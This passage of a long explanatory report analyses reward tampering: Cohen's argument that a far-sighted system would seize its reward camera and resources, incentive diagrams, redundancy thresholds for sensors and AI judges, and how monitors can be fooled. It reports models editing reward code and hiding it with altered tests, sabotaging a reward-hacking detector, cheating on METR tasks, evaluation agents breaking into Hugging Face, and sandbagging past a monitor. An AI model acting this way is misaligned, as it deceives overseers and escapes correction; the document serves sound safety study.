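The third premise, that the system has no strong built-in bias against the proximal model, keeps p from being tiny. Cohen accepts that a chess program would have such a bias, because "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler model than one in which reward comes from a memory cell in a computer on a planet called Earth. But a system that works in the physical world already needs a detailed model of cameras and computers, so adding that the reward depends on one of those cameras makes the model only slightly longer.

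An interviewer on Hear This Idea asked whether developers could cover the camera a few times during training and tell the system that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that this announcement would also have to be a signal, perhaps from a button. The model "reward is the number the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button" would then fit all the data. This proximal model is slightly more complicated than the original, while the distal model is unchanged. He thought it was worth investigating whether developers could add enough such complications to make a system disregard the proximal model altogether.

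The fourth premise, that the system can run a test without giving up much, might fail for a system that cares only about its next few rewards, since even a short experiment would use up a large part of the time that matters to it. The premise would also fail for a system that stops learning before it has a chance to experiment.

These four premises are enough to give the system a reason to tamper. The other two are the reasons tampering would be catastrophic. The fifth is that, if nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, a system with a wide enough range of actions can probably do it. The sixth is that a sufficiently advanced system will probably beat a weaker player at any game it is possible to win. Here, the system and people compete for control of the camera and the resources that protect it. A far-sighted system always has some use for more resources, because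 even raising the chance of full reward over the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷ is an improvement. Protecting the camera against asteroids, for example, takes energy that people need to live.

In his essay, Cohen estimates how likely each premise is to fail. He supposes that at least ten groups run very advanced systems without trying to avoid the premises, and gives the probability that each premise fails in at least a certain share of those systems. He deliberately made these figures more optimistic than his real views.

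| Premise | Where it might fail | Chance that it fails in at least a given share of systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human-level hypotheses | Narrow tasks such as chess | 10% (for a share of 5%) |
| 2. Rational information-seeking | Very cautious designs, or systems tied closely to human behaviour | 40% (for 40%), 5% (for 90%) |
| 3. No strong bias against the proximal model | Systems confined to small artificial worlds | 25% (for 35%), 3% (for 90%) |
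| 4. Cheap tests | Short horizons, or no further learning | 30% (for 30%), 3% (for 90%) |
| 5. Taking control is possible | Physical isolation together with the operator | 15% (for 10%) |
| 6. The stronger player wins | Systems no better than people at controlling resources | 5% (for 1%) |

He gives a 10 per cent chance that every such system breaks at least one premise. These numbers are one researcher's judgement, and he warns that their order may not match that of his real estimates, so the table does not show which premise he considers weakest. The second, third and fourth premises depend on how developers build and train the system, so developers can influence those most easily.

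Cohen expects that a far-sighted system would avoid small, visible acts of tampering, because people would notice and switch it off. It would wait until it could protect the camera from them. Its good behaviour before then would therefore be very weak evidence that it would not tamper later.

### Finding the incentive in a diagram

Designers can look for a possible incentive to tamper without imagining a planner that takes over the world. Everitt and colleagues do this in the 2019 paper with causal influence diagrams, which map what can affect what. A square stands for a decision, a diamond for the reward, and a circle for any other variable. Solid arrows show possible effects, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the system knows when it decides.

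For the vault, two routes lead from the system's action to its reward:

action → diamond → camera image → reward

action → camera lens → camera image → reward

The owners want the system to earn its reward by the upper route. The lower route passes through the lens, so interfering with the lens may be an instrumental goal. If no route from the action to the reward passed through the lens, the system would gain nothing by interfering with it.

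A diagram can rule out an incentive if it shows no route, but a route does not prove that there is an incentive, because an arrow only means that an effect is possible. For example, if the scoring program already gives every outcome full marks, the lower route exists but the system gains nothing by taking it.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives an exact definition of an "instrumental control incentive" for a system that makes a single decision. Suppose the system makes the decision that earns the most reward, and that decision has all its usual effects except that one variable takes the value it would have had under some other decision. If this changes the expected reward, the system has an instrumental control incentive on that variable.

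Suppose the vault's AI can either guard the diamond or tape up a photograph of it and stop guarding. If it guards, the camera shows the diamond on 90 per cent of nights. If it tapes up the photograph, the camera shows a diamond every night, so taping earns the most, with an average reward of 1. Now suppose the AI still chooses taping, with all its other effects, but the lens stays clear, as it would have if the AI had chosen to guard. If an unguarded diamond survives half the time, the average reward falls to 0.5. The difference shows that the AI earns reward by controlling the lens.

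Everitt, Carey and colleagues also prove that no test based on the diagram alone can do better than the graphical test. Some choice of probabilities creates the incentive if and only if the diagram has a route from the decision through the variable to the reward.

In one of their examples, the sensor is a person instead of a lens. A system earns reward for clicks on the posts it recommends, and its designers want it to suit the posts to the user's opinions. But the posts can also change those opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may gain by making the user's views more extreme and the clicks more predictable. The 2019 paper mentions a hypothesis that social media algorithms already influence users' emotions to collect more "likes". If that is right, deployed systems have been altering their human sensors without anyone instructing them to.

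The 2019 paper also works out what the incentive leads to in a small grid where an agent should bring diamonds to a goal area. The agent sees four squares at a time and can add a fake diamond to its own view by visiting a certain tile. It gets the highest observed reward by filling all four squares with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. In another grid, the reward settings are tiles on the floor, and the best policy changes them so that rocks count as well as diamonds, then collects both. The researchers calculated these policies rather than training a system to find them.

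Cohen disagrees with part of this analysis. He calls tampering with the reward function a "phantom" problem for systems that plan using a model of the world. He argues that if developers supply the function as a fixed part of such a system, the system has no model in which its actions could change the function. He agrees that the system could still falsify the observations that go into the function, so the photograph over the lens remains a problem on either view.

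A diagram is also limited to the arrows people think to draw. Before anyone knew about the Super Mario bug, a designer would have had no reason to draw an arrow from the player's moves directly to the score.

### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

All these analyses assume a system that picks actions because they lead to reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning will not generally produce such a system. During training, reward is a number in an update rule, and it strengthens whatever computations led up to it. The trained system's goals depend on which computations became stronger, so it may pursue diamonds or try to please its owners without pursuing reward at all.

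The host of Hear This Idea explained the objection using dogs. We usually picture a trainer handing out treats, and a dog that comes to want them and raids the cupboard. But suppose a breeder instead picks the dog from each litter that does a trick best and breeds from it. The dogs improve over the generations, although none has ever had a treat or knows that the breeder is selecting them.

Cohen takes the objection as a denial of his first premise, since a system that doesn't seek reward would have no reason to form hypotheses about where reward comes from. A commenter on his essay instead traces the disagreement to what the system aims for, using the example of a monk. The monk may correctly suppose that narcotics would feel better than any meditation and that taking them would change what he wants, and may refuse them for that reason. His hypotheses and planning are sound, but he doesn't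 aim to maximise the feeling. This is the better reading of Turner, whose objection denies an assumption behind all six of Cohen's premises, that the system chooses its actions to maximise predicted reward.

The first of Cohen's two replies is that the dispute is partly about words. A program that "just wants to win at chess" and a program that is certain that reward comes only from winning behave identically, so he would describe both as exceptions to his third premise. Anyone who expects a system in the open world to behave like this then has to explain how training gave it such a strong bias.

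The other reply is that a system that masters each new video game in the series within 50 attempts has to treat the score as evidence of what it should be doing. Cohen would be very surprised if a system that wasn't trying to get reward collected far more of it than any person could.

This second reply is partly persuasive, but using a score as evidence is different from valuing it. One player may learn from the score that coins matter and keep collecting them after the counter breaks, while another may learn to care about the counter itself. Both play identically while the counter works, so training can separate them only if it includes cases where the count doesn't match the coins collected. In those cases, training favours the player who follows the counter, because the counter supplies the reward. How likely a system is to become a reward-seeker therefore depends a good deal on whether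 it had opportunities to tamper during training.

Both sides also cite humans as evidence. Turner and his co-author Quintin Pope note that people do not generally devote their lives to maximising dopamine, although reinforcement shapes their brains. Cohen answers that people are not pure reinforcement learners. Many human drives are innate. People feel sexual attraction, for example, before any experience could have rewarded it. Animal experiments do not settle the matter. Everitt and colleagues cite a 1954 study in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre kept pressing a button that stimulated it, and forgot to eat and sleep. But these rats had already felt the stimulation, so Turner could say it had reinforced the pressing.

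Even if Turner is right, a capable system might interfere with its reward. His post quotes Pope as saying that an AI would probably want control of the button that delivers reward, to prevent training from changing its values. Its motive would differ from that of the system Cohen describes. If it truly valued diamonds, it would want to keep the camera accurate for its own use, though it might still send its trainers a false picture.

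### Selection without a plan

Tampering can also spread through a policy that contains no representation of reward. Suppose a small share of attempts tamper and earn 1, while honest attempts earn 0.6. A simple model of training updates the odds of tampering like this:

new odds = old odds × e^(η × (1 − 0.6))

Here η sets the size of each update. With η at 1, every update multiplies the odds of tampering by about 1.5, so tampering would grow from one attempt in a thousand to half of all attempts in about 17 updates. The formula does not depend on whether the system understands what it is doing.

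Under the formula, if the odds of tampering start at zero, they stay at zero, however much reward tampering would bring. This is one reason a model may never exploit a channel it can reach. It also helps explain why a few worked examples of cheating had such a large effect on some of the previously honest models in *Countdown-Code*. The same examples had no such effect on others, so real training is less predictable than the formula.

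Some of the conditions that would make Cohen's argument fail do not protect against tampering here. A system with a very short horizon has little reason to run experiments for distant rewards, but if tampering raises the score within a single attempt, training will still reinforce the tampering. The system also does not need to be especially capable, because it only has to find the fault by chance occasionally.

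A habit acquired this way might spread beyond the task where it began. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue in a position paper that very capable systems, if trained like today's models, could learn to deceive people for higher reward and could acquire goals that carry over to situations outside training. Researchers can test whether this happens on a smaller scale in existing models.

### What trained systems have done

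*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether mild gaming can develop into tampering. Researchers led by a team at Anthropic trained a language model on a sequence of tasks with faulty rewards. The first tasks rewarded it for agreeing with a user's political views, and a later one rewarded it for altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. The researchers then gave it a new task in which it had access to the code that computed its reward.

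The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about one in 730. In seven of those, it also altered the tests that would have revealed the change. A comparison model that had not gone through the sequence never tampered in 100,000 attempts. Further training against the milder behaviours made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

The rate was very low, the researchers had built the tasks to be easy to game, and the models are now old. The experiment is still useful as history because nobody had rewarded the model for editing its reward code. The tendency carried over from other tasks, and the formula for selection in a single task would not predict this transfer.

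*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, used more realistic tasks. The researchers chose programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were open to cheating. They gave the model information about possible cheats beforehand, either in extra training documents or in its instructions, so the study does not show how often a model would discover them unaided.

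At about the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded. In one test, the researchers asked it to help with code for a safety project to detect reward hacking. In 12 per cent of attempts, it tried to sabotage the work in a way that would have made the detector less effective. In this report's terms, a model that had learned to exploit one sensor tried to weaken another that was not yet in use.

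In another version, the model was told during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated, but showed much less of the other misbehaviour. The two versions were rewarded for the same kind of cheating but developed different dispositions. This is hard to explain if reward simply becomes the system's goal, and it fits Turner's view that training strengthens whatever reasoning produced the rewarded action. The result is weaker evidence about Cohen's argument, which concerns far more capable systems.

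By 2026, models cheated often enough to distort measurements of their abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR published estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust, and it had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

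These numbers count only the cheating that METR recognised. Any cheating it missed would have counted as success under all three methods, and an automated training process that missed the same cheating would have rewarded it.

The following month, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to focus mainly on how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less on stealing the answers.

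This resembles the behaviour in Cohen's first two premises, where a system works to find out where its score comes from. But METR had to infer the agents' motives from their recorded reasoning and actions, and an evaluation of hacking skills encourages break-ins anyway. Cohen's far-sighted planner would also wait until nobody could stop it. These agents did not, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days.

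## How many sensors must stay honest for redundancy to work?

A developer who doubts one sensor can install more and go with the majority. This recovers the truth if at most q sensors can be wrong and at least 2q + 1 measure the same thing, because the honest sensors then outnumber the others. However, a value for q is hard to justify when a system can reach all of the sensors and may earn reward by corrupting them.

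### Readings from other rooms

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. When the household robot reads full reward in the shower, no reading from anywhere else can contradict it. In the 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues consider "decoupled" feedback, which lets a system in one state learn about the reward of another. For example, a person who knows the goal and turns left reveals that the places on the left are at least as good as those on the right. A story can also describe the value of situations the system has never been in.

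In the formal version, a system in state s receives the name of a randomly chosen state and a reading of that state's reward. The reading is blank if the system cannot observe the chosen state from s. Whether a reading can be false depends on where the system receives it. A corrupt state may give false readings about any state, including itself, while every other state gives only true readings or blanks. This assumption suits faulty senses, since the water that short-circuits the robot's sensor in the shower has no effect in the kitchen. It suits human misjudgement less well, because a mistaken evaluation is wrong wherever the system receives it. The researchers suggest analysing such cases under different assumptions.

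The example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. Each pair in the table gives the reward of state 1 and then that of state 2.

| Feedback | Readings received in state 1 | Readings received in state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, blank) | (blank, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

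With ordinary feedback, the system can rule out only (1, 0), which would make both readings false. Decoupled feedback leaves (0, 1) as the only possible answer, because any other would mean that both states are corrupt.

This works because the two states agree. If state 2 had given (0, 0) instead, the system could detect that one of the states was corrupt but could not identify which one. Two observers can therefore detect a single corrupt state but cannot always correct it.

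### Why more than 2q observers are enough

Theorem 19 of the paper states that a system can always learn the true reward of every state if it can travel between any two states and can observe each state either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. Here q is the maximum number of states that can be corrupt.

The proof uses a majority vote. If a reading comes from a safe state, it is true by assumption. Otherwise, the system can collect at least 2q + 1 readings of the state's reward. At most q of them are false, so at least q + 1 are true, and the true readings all agree because the state has only one true reward. The majority is therefore right even if the corrupt states all give the same false value. For example, with q = 2 and five observers, at least three readings are true and at most two are false.

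The system still has to collect the readings. A system that wanders at random will eventually visit every state and observe every other state that is visible from it. Everitt and colleagues show that the expected time is at most

4 × D × A^(2D) × S³

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and D the longest expected journey between two states by the best route. With ten states, two actions and a D of 3, this comes to 768,000 steps. The bound is crude and assumes no planning, but it is finite.

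The system then faces an ordinary learning problem. Theorem 20 shows that the regret per step of a Bayesian agent maximising expected true reward shrinks to zero under these conditions. The same agent lost nearly all the reward it could have earned in Theorem 16, with only two corrupt states. It reasons the same way in both cases, but here it has readings that can contradict one another.

The result no longer holds if all n observers may be corrupt, because then q = n and the theorem would require n > 2n. The twin-world argument applies again. Everitt and colleagues write that the agent cannot distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which all states are corrupt "in a consistent manner". Adding a hundred observers that give the same readings would not help. Theorem 19 shows that the agent can learn the reward given a limit on the number of corrupt states, but the designers have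 to establish that limit by other means.

### Counting the sensors that can see a difference

The sensors in a real building seldom all measure the same thing. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, find the threshold for physical systems such as power grids and water networks, where each sensor may respond to only part of the state. A single receiver knows how the state changes over time and how each sensor should respond to it. An attacker controls up to q sensors and can make them report any numbers. The receiver doesn't know which sensors the attacker controls, but the set stays the same throughout. The researchers justify keeping the set fixed by assuming that taking over a sensor is slow compared with estimating the state.

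In a linear model where an attacker can corrupt up to q sensors, the receiver can always recover the state if and only if any two different states would give different honest readings on more than 2q sensors.

To see why 2q sensors are too few, suppose the attacker can control two sensors and only four respond to the diamond: a camera, a scale, a laser beam and a hardness probe. The camera and scale indicate that the diamond is present, but the laser and probe indicate that it is gone. The attacker could control either pair, so the receiver cannot tell whether the diamond is there.

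A fifth sensor that responds to the diamond would break the tie, but twenty thermometers would not, because they read the same whether or not the diamond is there. Redundancy depends on the number of sensors whose readings change when the diamond is missing, which may be far smaller than the number installed.

The proof of the converse is similar. If two states could each explain the readings with at most q compromised sensors, then every sensor outside those two groups would give the same reading for both states. The states would therefore differ on at most 2q sensors, which the condition rules out.

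Observing for longer can help, because a sensor counts if it shows the difference at any point during the observation period. For example, it takes two readings of a car's position to tell whether the car is moving. Fawzi and colleagues also show that controlling such a system is no easier than observing it, because if some controller can stabilise the system despite attacks on its sensors, the state can also be recovered from the readings.

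### Why the Byzantine generals need more

A similar problem in distributed computing has a higher threshold. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagine a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants by messenger. Some of the generals, perhaps including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

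Three generals cannot manage this if one is a traitor. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but his colleague claims to have heard "retreat". Either the colleague is lying or the commander gave two different orders. The lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases, and since the commander may be loyal, he has to attack. By the same reasoning, a loyal colleague who was told to retreat has to retreat. If the traitor is the commander, one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats.

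A fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell one another what they heard, and each follows the majority. Lamport and colleagues show that coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals.

The thresholds differ because of who receives the information. In the problem studied by Fawzi and colleagues, a corrupt sensor gives one false value to one receiver, which can compare it with all the others. A traitor can tell different generals different things, so the loyal ones need extra participants to establish what everyone said. The goals also differ, because the lieutenants may settle on any common order if the commander is a traitor. Their agreement therefore does not mean that the order was good.

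| Task | Number needed | With 1 corrupt | With 2 corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensure that a false reading is never unanimous | q + 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Let one receiver recover the truth | 2q + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Let several participants agree by unsigned messages | 3q + 1 | 4 | 7 |

A training process that collects every reading on one computer needs 2q + 1 sensors to tolerate q compromised ones. If several computers each calculate the reward and have to agree on it, the process needs 3q + 1 computers to tolerate q compromised ones. Lamport and colleagues show that unforgeable signatures remove this second requirement, so the honest computers can agree however many others are compromised. Signatures do not help in the same way with sensors, because a compromised sensor can sign a false reading.

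### Five sensors and one power cut

An engineer who cannot guarantee a maximum number of failures might estimate how likely they are. Suppose the vault has five sensors, each of which gives the wrong answer with probability 0.1, and the owners accept the majority's answer. If failures are independent, the probability that three or more sensors are wrong is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

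The group is wrong less than a tenth as often as a single sensor. Now suppose that a common cause also disables all five sensors 5 per cent of the time. This could be a power cut, smoke in the room or a faulty software update, provided that it makes all of them give the wrong answer. The majority then fails with probability

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.058

This is almost seven times the previous figure. The extra cause also raises each sensor's own failure rate, to 0.145. But even if the engineer improved the sensors until that rate was back at 0.1, the majority would still fail with probability 0.051. Adding more of the same sensors helps very little:

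| Sensors | Majority fails, independent failures | Majority fails, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.145 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.077 |
| 5 | 0.0086 | 0.058 |
| 11 | 0.0003 | 0.050 |

Adding more sensors affected by the common cause cannot bring the values in the last column below 0.05. That would require removing the common cause, or adding a sensor it does not affect and giving that sensor more weight. AI judges may share errors in a similar way.

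### When the system looks for joint failures

Both 0.0086 and 0.058 are failure rates when nobody is trying to cause failures. But a system that earns reward from the readings has a reason to seek out conditions in which most of the sensors fail.

Suppose the vault's AI considers 500 plans that would lose the diamond, and each has an independent chance of 0.0086 of fooling the majority. The chance that at least one plan works is

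1 − (1 − 0.0086)^500 ≈ 0.99

If the AI finds that plan and it keeps working, the AI can use it to make the majority fail every night. The engineer's figure may have been a good estimate for a vault that nobody was trying to cheat. With eleven sensors, each plan would have only about a 0.0003 chance of working, but the AI would still have about a 95 per cent chance of finding one that works among 10,000 plans.

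More sensors can still make tampering less attractive. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.6 a night for honest work or 1 for successful tampering, and loses 10 for each sensor it corrupts. Over 100 nights, tampering earns 40 more than honest work before subtracting these losses. That exceeds the 30 lost by corrupting a majority of five sensors, but not the 60 lost by corrupting a majority of eleven. Over 1,000 nights the gain is 400, and the owners would need about 80 sensors to remove the incentive.

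This protection works only if the system has to corrupt each sensor separately. If all the readings pass through one cable, a device that replays last night's data defeats eighty sensors as easily as five. For a similar reason, Christiano and colleagues do not regard extra sensors as a solution for the vault. The AI would still choose its actions by how the result looks on the sensors, however many there are.

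The way the readings are combined also matters if training finds tampering by trial and error. If the reward is the average of five readings, each corrupted sensor adds 0.2, so training can reinforce tampering with one sensor at a time. Under a majority vote with perfectly reliable sensors, corrupting one or two brings no reward at all, and the system has to stumble on three together. Random errors partly undo this advantage. Suppose the diamond has gone and each untouched sensor still has a 0.1 chance of showing it:

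| Sensors corrupted | Probability that the majority shows a diamond |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0086 |
| 1 | 0.052 |
| 2 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1 |

Each step toward tampering now raises the expected reward, so training can reinforce that step. More reliable sensors can therefore also make tampering harder to learn by accident.

### What a controlled channel can hide

A majority vote treats sensors as interchangeable, but it can be more useful to consider which situations each sensor can distinguish. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, October 2026), a theoretical paper, describes a sensor by the groups of situations that give the same reading on it. The paper then supposes that a system controls one sensor and can make it show any reading, while an evaluator accepts a set of readings only if some real situation would produce all of them.

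The system can then make one situation look like another exactly when the controlled channel is the only one whose readings differ between them. Suppose the vault has an ordinary camera and a hardness probe, and the AI controls the probe.

| Situation | Camera | True reading of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Bright stone | Hard |
| Glass copy | Bright stone | Soft |
| Empty pedestal | No stone | Nothing |

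If a glass copy is on the pedestal, the AI can make the probe read "hard", and the owners conclude that they have a diamond. If the pedestal is empty, the same tampering fails because no situation produces both a picture of an empty pedestal and a "hard" reading. The evaluator can detect that something is wrong, though it may not be able to tell which channel is false.

By Mahran's criterion, a second identical camera adds nothing here because it cannot distinguish any situations that the existing channels cannot. An X-ray detector would expose the copy if it could tell diamond from glass and the AI could not influence it. A second camera may still help if the first one breaks, but the criterion covers only which situations a set of working instruments can distinguish, so it leaves out breakdowns and the averaging of errors.

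The result depends on two conditions. The evaluator must compare the channels, and the channels the AI doesn't control must keep giving true readings whatever it does. If the AI controls both the camera and the probe, it can make an empty pedestal appear to hold a diamond. If it controls every channel in the vault, no true reading is left to contradict it. Mahran's model also treats readings as exact, whereas real sensors are imprecise, which makes situations harder to tell apart.

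Mahran relates this to an experiment by Li and colleagues in which models deliberately did badly on tests while another model, the monitor, checked their reasoning against their answers. Of the attempts that lowered the score, the monitor approved 2 to 6 per cent when the models had no information about it and 16 to 36 per cent when they did. The comparison caught most of these attempts, even though the models wrote both the reasoning and the answers. A model under stronger pressure to make the two match might evade detection more often, and the monitor would have no outside record to check them against.

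### Honest reports of false evidence

Several observers can also agree because they all rely on the same false evidence. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies this in a simulated mobile network. A learned controller manages the load on each cell, the area served by one base station. A monitor hands control to a simpler, verified controller if the load gets too close to a limit. Some measurements come from handsets, which an attacker can own, and others from counters inside the base stations.

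One proposal is to monitor AI agents in such networks by checking how well each agent's report matches what the others expect. Al-Eryani shows that if such a monitor reads only the agents' messages, it cannot be guaranteed to withstand even one corrupted channel, because the attacker can tamper with everything it reads.

In the simulation, five agents read overlapping sets of measurements, and each honestly reported the correct inference from them. No agent's trust score fell below 0.48, even though the load left the safe range at step 16 and eventually deviated from its target by 35 times the permitted amount. As a control, Al-Eryani altered one agent's report, and that agent's trust score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. The monitor could therefore detect an agent that disagreed with the others, but it missed false evidence that misled them all consistently.

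To make the false readings fit together, the attacker has to know precisely how the network responds. In the paper's trials, the attack was detectable 76 per cent of the time when the attacker's model of the network had a 0.5 per cent error, and 92 per cent of the time when it had a 1 per cent error. This supports the idea that redundancy makes tampering harder, although a system that can experiment may improve its model.

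A monitor can also tolerate more corrupted channels when it has a narrower question to answer. In a network of six cells, a monitor could withstand one corrupted channel if it had to determine the load on every cell, but three if it only had to determine whether the total load was too high. The vault's owners might benefit in the same way, since they want to know whether the diamond is there and don't need to reconstruct everything in the room.

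Measurements that the attacker cannot influence help even more. With three such base-station counters, the monitor could work out the load from those alone, even if all six handset channels were false. This corresponds to the safe states in Theorem 19. With only two such counters, the network could tolerate one corrupted channel.

The monitor can also stay safe without identifying the true explanation of the readings if it switches to the verified controller whenever at least one possible explanation would be dangerous. Under a similar attack, this kept the deviation at 0.58 of the limit. However, an attacker can force the switch at will, even when nothing is wrong.

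Al-Eryani uses a simplified linear model and is more confident in the mechanisms than in the exact numbers. The model also assumes that the attacker controls the same channels throughout. An attacker that switches channels can defeat some networks that would withstand an attacker that does not.

### The glass diamond

A good glass copy on the pedestal looks the same as the diamond on every camera in the vault. An inspection would find all the cameras working correctly, so the owners might reasonably set q, the number of compromised sensors, at zero. The condition given by Fawzi and colleagues requires the difference between the diamond and the copy to show on more than 2q cameras, which here means at least one. It shows on none, so the owners cannot recover the truth, and adding more cameras would not help.

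In the terms of Theorem 19, every observer is consistently corrupt, because each gives the reading a real diamond would give. The cause is in the scene, so a majority vote among the cameras cannot correct the error.

A hardness probe would separate diamond from glass. One probe is enough if nothing can corrupt it, and three sensors that each detect the difference are enough if one of them may give a false reading. But a thief who knows about the probes can bring a harder stone, like the rock that matched the diamond's hardness in the program by Roger and colleagues. Measuring weight, hardness and how the stone bends light would leave fewer objects that could pass, and would probably make a suitable copy more expensive.

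A stone that matched the diamond in every property the owners care about would be as good as a diamond to them. The danger is that a substitute could differ in a property they care about but do not measure. A jeweller could list most such properties for a diamond, but the list for a computer program would have to include its behaviour on every input that matters, and few test suites come close to covering all of that.

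## Do several AI judges count as several independent sensors?

Several AI judges usually don't count as several independent sensors, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimates that nine AI judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent ones. A developer who counted them as nine sensors would be far too confident in their verdict. The danger is greater when the verdict is also the reward, because training then pushes the policy towards answers that fool all the judges at once.

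Some of these judges are reward models, which developers train to score answers using human comparisons. Others are general-purpose language models that developers ask to assess answers.

### Mean, minimum or a penalty for disagreement

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways of combining the scores of several reward models:

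mean = sum of the scores / number of models

minimum = lowest score

penalised mean = mean − λ × variance of the scores

The number λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. In this invented example, five models score three answers and λ is 0.5.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Bad, but fools one model | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 3.4 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
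| Bad, but fools all five | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The mean works if some models' overestimates cancel others' underestimates, but one large overestimate can make it fail, as in the second row. The minimum works if at least one model does not overrate the bad answer, but it also penalises a good answer that a single model underrates. The penalised mean relies on the models disagreeing where they are wrong. All three rules score the answer in the third row above the sound one.

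The scores also need a common scale. Human comparisons fix only the difference in score between two answers to the same question, so a reward model could add 10 to the score of every answer to it and still fit the data. Its score would then never be the minimum. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevented this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a training term that pulls scores towards zero.

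### Ensembles against over-optimisation

Coste and colleagues tested whether these rules prevent over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the reward model's score after true quality has begun to fall. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgement and trained five smaller reward models on its preferences. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. They could then use the large model to check the policy's answers.

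In one test, the policy wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest combined score from several reward models. No over-optimisation occurred when the scores were combined by taking their minimum or a penalised mean, but it did occur with the plain mean when the labels were noisy. The ensembles improved on a single reward model by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones.

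Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The minimum and the penalised mean reduced it, but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original policy. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large to stop it, and the final policy was noticeably worse.

These five reward models, however, started from the same pretrained language model and learned from the same data. They differed only in the random seed of the last training stage. Eisenstein and colleagues made their ensembles more varied by pretraining five language models from scratch and fine-tuning each five times, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size.

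All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed about answers that one of them had picked out as best. Models with the same pretraining overrated those answers too, while models with different pretraining gave them significantly lower scores. Variety in pretraining therefore made a better ensemble. On a summarisation task, a larger reward model served as the evaluator and compared each chosen summary with one from the original policy:

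| What chose the summary | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five models with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with separate pretraining | 90% |

All members of the ensemble shared some errors, even when they were pretrained separately. After training against an ensemble for helpfulness, a policy wrote about half its answers as lists. Only about 8 per cent of answers in the human data were lists, and people had rejected them as often as they had preferred them. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was rewarded for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was rewarded for factual accuracy.

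Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members of an ensemble disagree mainly about borderline answers. Training moves the policy far from those, to answers unlike any in the human data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong way. A penalty for disagreement has no effect when they do.

More members would not solve this, because averaging reduces only the errors that members do not share. Similarly, more sensors would not protect the vault from a power cut that disables them all. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reduces reward hacking when the reward models come from one distribution, such as repeated training runs. This result fits the gains in both experiments, but repeated runs can still share errors.

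Later work has mostly confirmed the mixed result. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that a single reward model with three output layers did about as well as three separate models. This means ensembles can need less compute, but it also suggests that the separate models added little independent information.

Using models from different developers is not enough either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models from four families, one of them the policy itself, judged the policy's answers to school mathematics problems, and the average of their judgements was the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it declined while the reward continued to rise. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) argues more generally that evaluators with different seeds or models may still make the same errors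 in the region that optimisation reaches.

### How often models are wrong together

Two accurate judges agree most of the time because both are right, so a high rate of agreement does not show that they share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures agreement only on questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one collection of four-option questions, pairs drawn from 71 models chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random choice among the wrong options. On another collection, with 349 models, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

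Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for company and architecture. Choosing more accurate judges may therefore make a panel less independent.

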